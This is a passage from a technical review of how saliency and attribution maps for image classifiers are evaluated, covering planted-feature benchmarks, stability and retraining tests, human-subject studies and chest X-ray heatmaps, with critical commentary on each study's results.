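Earlier work by Chizat and Bach shows that, in the infinite-width limit, training finds a max-margin solution if it converges. But Shah and colleagues prove only that one max-margin solution has these gradients. There may be other max-margin solutions, and the theorem doesn't establish which one training finds. The experiment with 10,000 units suggests that ordinary training does find a leaking solution, at least for lists of ten numbers. For deep networks and real images, the evidence for leakage is experimental.

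### Why adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

Adversarially trained networks were just as accurate on BlockMNIST, but their gradients marked only the digit. On the ten-number data, the gradient of a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every coordinate clearly singled out the coordinate that carried the label.

A little arithmetic suggests why. An attacker who moves each of the first five numbers by 0.35 against the label changes their sum by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the answer of any network that adds them up. A network that ignores small values is safer:

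$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[ \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1) \big]$$

Here a coordinate contributes to the score only if its size exceeds 1/3. If the label is +1, the attack lowers the signal from 1 to 0.65, which still contributes 0.95, and each of the four silent coordinates subtracts only 0.05. The total is 0.75, so the answer remains correct. Before the attack, the silent coordinates are zero, well inside the flat region, so their gradients are zero, while the gradient of the signal is 3.

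Shah and colleagues prove that this network has a clean gradient, but they only conjecture that adversarial training produces it. The conjecture can't be right as written for ten coordinates. It covers attacks of nearly 0.5. At 0.49, the signal contributes 0.53 and each of the other four subtracts 0.47, so the network gets the answer wrong. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to 0.49 would make the answer correct and keep the gradient clean. The general idea may therefore still be right, but this doesn't prove it.

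Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) offer a geometric explanation in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. A network's decision boundary is the set of images at which its prediction switches from one class to another, and the boundary's *normal vector* points straight across it. Let $x'$ be the boundary point nearest to the image $x$, and $n$ the normal vector there. If the gradient $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance in a region around $x$ that includes $x'$, then

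$$\| n - g(x) \| \le \lambda \, \| x - x' \|$$

The inequality follows almost directly from the assumption, because $n$ is defined as the gradient at $x'$. The substantive claim is that adversarial training makes $\lambda$ small. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and ranged from 0.41 to 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Some of that drop may only reflect smaller gradients, since two short vectors are close together whatever their directions. The link to better-looking maps is also inconsistent. Closer agreement with the boundary went with better scores on two measures of how well the gradient map located the object (correlations of 0.40 and 0.46), but not on two others (0.07 and −0.19).

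Whatever the cause, the cleaner map after adversarial training is a map of a different network from the original. The same is true after training on noisy images. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from Fashion-MNIST and three other data sets.

### X-SHIELD

Some newer methods use the gradient during training to influence which pixels the network relies on. Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, add three steps to ordinary training:

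1. Divide the image into 64 squares and use the size of the gradient to estimate each square's importance.
2. Paint the least important squares in the image's average colour. At the lowest setting, 3%, this hides about two squares.
3. Run the network on both versions and penalise differences between the two predictions.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, taken in both directions and added up:

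$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'), p(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is the image with hidden squares.

Accuracy rose in 13 of 14 combinations of data set and network. On Fashion-MNIST it rose from 93.90% to 95.31% with one network and from 93.94% to 95.07% with another. But hiding random squares gave 95.18% and 95.03%, and across all the data sets the two ways of hiding did not differ significantly. Using the gradient to choose the squares therefore seems to add little to the gain from hiding them. Sevillano-García and colleagues also compared ordinary training with the best of several hiding rates, which favours their method.

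To test the explanations, they ran LIME ten times on each of 300 images. LIME's explanations were more consistent and relied on fewer squares for networks trained with X-SHIELD than for networks trained with random hiding. Random hiding did better on *prescriptivity*, which measures how well the explanation matches the model at a nearby input of a different class. EIN Presswire's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Machine Intelligence Research*, nevertheless describes X-SHIELD's explanations as more prescriptive. It puts the extra training time at about 31%.

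None of this shows whether X-SHIELD reduces leakage, because the experiments had no planted features and did not score gradient maps. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since it uses the gradient to pick out the unimportant squares, and a square with a leaked gradient would look important and stay visible.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a planted-feature test from photographs. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appeared in 1,000 images of each kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

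Accuracy tests support the claim that the scene network relies little on the objects. That network was 94.0% accurate with the objects and 95.5% without them, but only 9.8% accurate when grey replaced the scenery. The object network was 93.1% accurate on grey backgrounds and 9.7% without objects. Yang and Kim claim only that the objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, which is easier to defend than a claim about exactly which pixels either network uses.

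They scored six attribution methods in three ways:

- *Model contrast* is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network.
- *Input dependence* is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the object less attribution than the scenery it covers. A random choice of region would score about 50%.
- *Input independence* uses a dog-like patch, adjusted by computer until adding it barely changes any class score. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the attribution of its region by less than 10%.

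Grad-CAM did best of the six methods on model contrast. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both input dependence and input independence. On input independence, most of the other methods gave the patch much more attribution in over 80% of images. The plain gradient had low model contrast, however, so the ranking of the methods depends on which score is used.

The input independence score is the least convincing. Suppose one part of the patch raises the class score by 2 and another part lowers it by 2. The total doesn't change, but a method that divides the score among pixels is right to mark both parts. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so the map would show the +2 without the −2 that cancels it, and a correct attribution could be counted as a false positive.

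### Misleading backgrounds and other bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted the kind of flaw that developers hope to find with saliency maps. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, but placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background.

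Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps from 15 methods with two answer keys. The first key spread all the relevance evenly over the background. The second weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. With the second key, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and they concluded that the methods can reveal this kind of flaw.

The scores need careful interpretation because they can depend heavily on the key. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08 with the first key but 0.89 and 0.98, the two highest scores, with the second. This is probably because their maps are almost entirely dark apart from a few bright spots, so they look very different from an evenly lit background but closely resemble each other. The second key also partly measures whether a method's maps are consistent with one another.

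The methods were less useful for other bugs. When Adebayo and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps of those images looked much like maps from a network trained with the correct labels (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99). They also gave Fashion-MNIST images to networks trained on other data. The table compares maps from one of these networks, trained on MNIST digits, with maps of the same images from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

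| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |

For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the two networks' pixel rankings were unrelated but the maps looked alike, so someone checking them by eye could easily miss that the network had never been trained on images of clothing.

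### Making sure that the network uses the planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object to both of these photographic tests in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on the birds and dogs and found that it could also reach high accuracy on the animals alone. The 97% accuracy on backgrounds shows that the background was sufficient, but not that the network ignored the animal, so an answer key that gives the animal zero relevance may be wrong.

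They solve this by making every other clue to the label unreliable. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise swap it for the other label. A network that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which for $r = 0.5$ is 50%, the same as guessing. Next they alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class. Any network that does much better than 50% must be using the watermark.

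The answer key must also allow for *missing* features. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top, so a map that marks this space is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed, and measure the share of all attribution inside it:

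$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{region}} |R_i|}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

In one test, researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue planted in a region of the image. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should fall inside that region, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all fell short. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map of random noise would have put about 40% there.

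Those numbers are poor, but 100% may be too strict a target. The easiest way to detect that part of a photograph is too bright is to compare it with the rest, so pixels outside the altered region may help a network predict accurately. These pixels contain no information about the label by themselves, much like the shared-noise features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

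Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, go further and set the network's weights by hand. A network they had trained on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. They argue that high accuracy can't show which planted features a network has learned. They apply this criticism to earlier synthetic benchmarks, including the work of Arras and colleagues, whose CLEVR-XAI benchmark consists of questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects.

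Their own network names the most common colour among patches on a plain background. Its basic part detects a single whole number $N$:

$$I_N(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(v) - I_{>N}(v)\big), \quad I_{>i}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - i - 1)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $v$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. A detector for 5 therefore gives $1 - 0 = 1$ when $v = 5$, and $1 - 1 = 0$ when $v = 6$. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise one exact colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Each class score is a pixel count, so every pixel of a given colour matters equally. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP, found the coloured patches but gave some of their pixels positive scores and others negative ones, even where neighbouring pixels had similar colours.

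Zhang and colleagues also built the network to react to unfamiliar images. Extra channels respond to any colour outside the planned set and feed random signals into the count. If a removal test fills deleted pixels with such a colour, the score changes for reasons unrelated to the deleted pixels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that conventional removal tests are unreliable.

Setting the weights by hand makes it certain which pixels the network uses, but it also makes the network unusual. Each detector's output peaks exactly at the number it is set to detect and falls off on both sides, so every correctly coloured pixel is at a kink, where the derivative does not exist. Gradient methods may do worse there than on a trained network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scores from designed networks alone could be biased, and they use the test only to catch methods that fail. A method that passes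 could still be wrong about a trained network.

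## Stability tests: whether maps survive small changes

A stability test compares the maps before and after a change that should not affect the explanation, such as adding faint noise to the image. It needs no planted features, but it is hard to tell whether a change in the map was justified.

### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the images and the network together so that the two changes cancelled out. They trained a network on MNIST with pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it reached 98.3% accuracy. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and corrected the biases in the first layer of a copy of the network. If a unit has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the shift is $m$, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$:

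$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The later layers receive the same values as before, so the two networks make identical predictions.

Take a single linear unit, $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, and the image $(1, 0.5)$, for which $z = 3$. After the shift the image is $(0, -0.5)$, the bias is 2, and $z$ is still 3. The attributions are:

| Method | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
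| Plain gradient | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, reference fixed at zero | (3, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, reference shifted to stay black | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The MNIST maps followed the same pattern. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same, and LRP maps changed.

Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference of zero gives different maps after the shift because zero meant black before it and means white afterward. The natural remedy is to shift the reference with the data. Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients passes if the reference is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the shifted data. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant. No uniform reference matches that shift, and the pattern showed up in the maps. But if the same checkerboard is also added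 to the reference, the second network's output matches the first's at every point on the path, so the attributions are the same. The test is therefore a good reason to state the reference, but only a weak argument against Integrated Gradients. Gradient times input has a bigger problem, because its reference is always zero and the user can't shift it.

The plain gradient passes partly because of the change that Kindermans and colleagues chose. If the first pixel of the linear unit ran from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, and its weight fell from 3 to 0.3 to compensate, the gradient would be $(0.3, -2)$, and the second pixel would outrank the first by absolute value. Gradient times input would still be $(3, -1)$. Rescaling each feature separately is routine with tabular data, and the plain gradient would fail a test based on it, while gradient times input would pass. Kindermans and colleagues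 claim only that at least one harmless transformation makes many methods give misleading attributions.

### Faint noise on one image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed the image and kept the network fixed. They used 512 ImageNet photographs, a small classifier called SqueezeNet and three methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 of the 255 brightness levels, under 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000 with each method. Each photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so chance alone would give about 2%.

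The maps kept their overall shape, however, and the changes were mostly local. They would still be nearly as useful for seeing which object mattered, but reading off individual pixels would be badly misleading. People can also deliberately alter a map far more drastically than random noise does, without changing the prediction or how the image looks.

### Curvature and smoothing

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so noise in the input can't affect it. In a network, a small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up inside a hidden unit, so Ghorbani and colleagues expect larger images to have more fragile maps. Maps of the small CIFAR-10 photographs held up better than those of ImageNet photographs. By the same reasoning, MNIST maps should be steadier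 still, but the experiments didn't include MNIST.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put the argument in terms of geometry. All the images with the same class score form a surface, much as a contour line joins points of equal height, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be sharply curved. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. Then

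$$\| n(x) - n(\tilde{x}) \| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(x, \tilde{x})$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. On a circular contour of radius 0.1 the curvature is 10, so moving 0.05 along it turns the gradient by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

In a ReLU network these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite and the bound says nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus:

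$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The bend becomes gentler as $\beta$ decreases from large values, where the function is almost a ReLU. When a unit's input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The derivative rises from 0.007 to 0.993 with $\beta = 50$, and from 0.475 to 0.525 with $\beta = 1$. The maximum curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights, so lowering $\beta$ lowers this bound.

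One way to make maps more stable is to keep the trained weights, replace the activation functions with softplus ($\beta$ around 1) and compute the map from the resulting network. On deliberately altered images, this brought the maps back close to the originals. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies, had a similar effect. The two methods are provably equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution, but for deep networks the maps have only been observed to look alike. The softplus method takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes 10 to 50 of each. Both methods describe a smoothed network rather than the one that made the prediction.

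Another option is to make the network itself smoother. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the bound to ReLU networks, where it depends only on the weights. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore lowers the bound.

### Steady maps that contain little

Stability scores depend heavily on how one measures the change. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the worst result for each photograph. They also proposed a method of their own, ERIG. It follows the same path as Integrated Gradients, but divides each step's change in score almost equally among the pixels unless their gradients differ a lot. These are some of the results for a ResNet101, where lower is steadier:

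| Method | Change in the map | Relative change in the map per relative change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

SmoothGrad is about five times steadier than Integrated Gradients on the first measure, but Integrated Gradients is more than three times steadier on the second, relative measure. The first measure depends on the size of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would improve the result a hundredfold without changing how the map looks. This probably explains much of ERIG's large lead on that measure, since ERIG gives each pixel only a tiny share of the class score. On the relative measure, ERIG is still the steadiest of the three, by a factor of 28.

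Even a relative measure can't rule out an uninformative map, since a method that gave every pixel the same fixed score would be perfectly stable. ERIG has a setting that moves it towards equal shares. Raising it made the maps steadier, but they located objects best at an intermediate value. Myana and colleagues therefore warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee faithfulness. Randomisation tests have the opposite weakness, since pure noise does well on them.

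### Different methods, same prediction

Krishna and colleagues found that rank correlations between methods explaining the same prediction were low, and called this the disagreement problem. Thackshanaramana (2026) reports in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that they also found practitioners could not reliably resolve it.

They probably could not have done so from the maps alone. In the rescaled linear unit above, the plain gradient ranks the second pixel first, while gradient times input ranks the first pixel first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution. The choice between them depends on which of these one wants to know.

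Agreement between methods is not strong evidence either. Gradient times input and LRP's epsilon rule provably give identical results on ReLU networks, so a user who has one map learns nothing from the other.

### Retrained copies of one model

Two networks with the same design and training data can also give different maps if their training involved different random choices. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with pools of 100 networks. The networks within a pool differed in their starting weights, the order of their training images, their *dropout* (randomly switching off units during training) or all three.

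The Fashion-MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with pool averages between 92.7% and 93.1% and a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points within each pool. The near-best networks still disagreed on individual test images. The share of images with any disagreement was typically below 20% for Fashion-MNIST but reached about 50% for CIFAR-10.

Apicella and colleagues then measured how much the top-ranked pixels overlapped between networks, using only pairs that predicted the same class for the image. New starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than a new training order or new dropout, although the difference was small on the two image sets. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP showed similar trends. Occlusion uses no derivatives, so noisy gradients alone are unlikely to explain these trends. Restricting the comparison to the most accurate networks hardly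 changed the overlap on images, so picking the best few networks would not have made the explanations consistent.

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared maps on a different task, predicting how authentic people find AI-generated images. They trained new top layers for each of six pretrained networks from ten random seeds. Grad-CAM maps from copies of the same network had an average correlation of 0.99 for four networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME, the averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Agreement between different networks was generally weak. For a method that masks small squares of the image, it was close to zero, except between two closely related networks (0.35).

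The correlations of 0.99 probably overstate the maps' stability, because the lower layers were frozen, so Grad-CAM combined the same channels every time and only their weights could vary. Similar predictions also did not guarantee similar maps. The DenseNet161 copies agreed on their predictions about as well as the ResNet152 copies (correlations of 0.90 and 0.91), but the overlap between their top 5% of pixels was 0.41, against 0.77 for ResNet152. Consistent maps could also mislead. Two of the networks with a correlation of 0.99 had mostly learned to predict image quality, and their predictions had almost no relation to authenticity once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality.

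Attributions can also disagree between models that predict the same labels, though the models' underlying scores may differ. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP attributions on 24 tabular data sets and found a rank correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons between such models. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type and conflicted mainly between types, such as decision trees and linear models.

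Coarser maps may be more reproducible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares models by scoring regions of the image instead of single pixels, and the comparisons stayed stable across training seeds for two image networks. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that noise reshuffles a map's individual pixels but does not change its broad shape.

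### Whether the map or the model is unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the saliency methods for their result. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the noisy one, so if the two gradients differ, the network's behaviour has changed. This defence is sound for the plain gradient, but it doesn't make the map useful to someone who wants an explanation that would still hold if the camera had added a little noise. For example, the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ does jump at $x = 10$, but the jump matters only if the question is about very small changes.

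Some instability comes from the method itself. LIME, RISE and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so they can give different maps for the same network and image. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this from the effect of retraining by changing one random seed at a time, first the model's and then SHAP's. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on two small tabular data sets, while SHAP's own randomness caused more on two larger ones. Taking more samples should reduce the disagreement caused by SHAP's randomness but can't affect the disagreement caused by retraining.

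The reverse experiment keeps the attribution method and changes the training. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained some networks in the usual way and others to place images of the same class close together in their internal representation. Grad-CAM maps tended to be steadier under small changes to the image for the second group, so part of the instability in the first group came from the networks. The steadier maps also differed less from one class to another, which makes them less useful for explaining why the network chose a particular class. Wang and colleagues' work on adversarial training likewise cites evidence that some ways of making predictions robust also make attributions robust.

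Myana and colleagues try to divide a single change in a map between the two causes. One part comes from a change in how the class score rises along the path, and they regard this as the change a faithful method should report. The other part comes from changes in the gradients that determine how the score is divided among the pixels. This second part is not pure error, since the gradients also belong to the network, and they accept that it carries information.

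When retrained copies of a network produce different maps, each map may be correct about its own network. The variation matters most to people who want to learn about the data, for instance which parts of a shirt distinguish it from a coat. They can't tell from a single map whether another equally accurate network would have used the same parts. Apicella and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting how often each feature reaches the top ranks, alongside any averaged map.

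## Studies with people and in medicine

A map can pass every automatic test and still not help the person looking at it. Studies with people measure whether maps help someone predict a model's answers, notice its mistakes or make better decisions. Medical researchers also compare maps with the regions that radiologists mark on the same images, which measures agreement with radiologists rather than usefulness.

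### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, a task called *forward simulation*. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this task to find out how accurate an explanation has to be. They showed 200 participants graphs of artificial time series, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly decided whether an AI chose class A or class B. Because they had simulated the AI, they knew which stretch mattered, and they made the highlighting overlap with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers in 20 more rounds without feedback.

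People predicted worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and lower overlap reduced the size of this group rather than making everyone slightly worse. Some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

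Baer and colleagues chose time series because people can often guess a classifier's answer to a photograph by recognising the object. This choice also limits how widely their result applies, because one highlighted stretch of a graph is much easier to read than a speckled gradient map.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which three groups of people learned to predict an image classifier's answers. During a short training phase, one group saw saliency maps of the classifier, one saw no maps, and one saw maps of whatever stands out visually in the image, which contain no information about the classifier. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new images. Nobody saw maps at this stage, because a map can reveal the answer. People trained with the uninformative maps predicted worse than those trained without maps. A method that mostly copies the outlines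 of the image might do similar harm.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images.

### Choosing between good and faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs together with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

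| Maps shown | Normal model | Model that relied on the background | Model trained with some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions, so the background model is the better test of the maps. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal model's. Every method had appeared able to reveal reliance on the background in the automatic comparison, so evidence in a map may not be enough to change a viewer's decision. Since all the participants saw maps, we can't tell from the study how well they would have done without any.

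Some studies instead collect people's opinions of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated plain-gradient maps of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They judged whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure how convincing a map is, but they may be a poor measure of understanding, because Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings correlated with their success at prediction only when the explanations were fully correct.

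*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave people a more objective task, naming the object that a heatmap highlighted in a picture with at least two objects. But people would also do well on that task if they were shown an outline drawn by hand, with no model involved.

### Doctors working with heatmaps

In a survey by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 28 doctors and 5 medical students rated different ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray. These are some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

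| | No explanation | Heatmap | Box around the finding | Box and written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Complete | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Usable in practice | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

The heatmap did worse than no explanation on every measure except completeness. Participants also assessed one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each format, and made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. This last result is weak because two cases per format are too few to separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the cases. The examples came from different systems and data sets, so the survey compares styles of presentation, not attribution methods.

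*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to about one, and their reading time fell by roughly a quarter. But they had already seen every scan before they got the heatmaps, and a second look without heatmaps might also have been faster and more accurate. Radiologists can also infer from a bright spot that the model has found something, so the gain could come from the model's prediction as much as from its explanation.

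*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separated the heatmap from the AI's verdict by showing X-ray readers the heatmap first and the verdict and its confidence afterwards. When the AI was right, readers were significantly more accurate after seeing the verdict than with the plain image. This improvement was measured across both steps, so it isn't evidence that the heatmap helped.

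There is better evidence for saliency maps. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with saliency masks were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. An explanation should have both effects, and a map that only made people trust the AI more would not produce the second. But the benefit may depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

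### How closely maps match radiologists' markings

The usual measure of how well a map locates a finding is the *pointing game*, which counts a hit if the map's brightest point falls inside the region that radiologists marked. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. They tested Grad-CAM there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 of the Stanford findings, they could compare the maps with radiologists who had each marked the most representative point.

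| Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 520 with a human comparison | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Stanford, all 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% | – |
| NIH, 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% | – |
| Hanoi, 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% | – |

The hit rate varied widely between diseases, which the averages don't show. With DenseNet-121, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and always in about the same place, so a map could hit it without responding much to the individual X-ray.

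Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with human experts. According to *AutoSIGHT* (2025), Grad-CAM located disease best, but all seven methods did poorly compared with the experts. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the average overlap was 24% below the human benchmark, with the widest gaps for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. Both kinds would be expected to be hard to locate with Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

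Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested heatmaps from four vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Their study, accepted at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026, compared the heatmaps with radiologists' markings and with anatomical templates, which show where a disease usually appears. On typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates, according to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). On unusual cases, however, two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, located the disease from the image.

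In a typical case, the usual place and the actual place are the same, so the first result doesn't support the report's interpretation that the models often highlight the usual place instead of the actual one. Only unusual cases can distinguish between the two, and MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did well on those.

It is also unclear whether these heatmaps are attributions. The Russian report calls them attention maps, but the principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Faizan said that removing the diagnostic information made the locations less accurate. That would also fit a model that predicts the location as a second output, which can be correct even if the model reached its diagnosis some other way.

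### Using maps to catch errors at a new hospital

A hospital that installs a classifier needs to know which of its diagnoses are wrong, without radiologists' markings to check them against. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps could provide a warning. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

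If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A uniform map gives 1.

They then computed the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher $E$ than a randomly chosen false alarm, which would be 0.5 for a useless measure. At the NIH, this probability was 0.48 for DenseNet-121 and 0.52 for the transformer. The models' *margin*, which is how far the class score lay above the decision threshold, gave 0.65 and 0.66. Combining $E$ with measures of confidence changed the detection of false alarms by between −0.023 and +0.005 across the models and hospitals.

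The worst of these results came from DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the combined detector learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with correct findings, so the detector's rule was wrong there. Of DenseNet-121's positive findings in Hanoi, 56.6% were false alarms. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ reduced it only to 50.3%.

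Both models' maps passed a randomisation test. Randomising the last layer's weights reduced the maps' average rank correlation with the originals to 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they were of little use for finding errors.

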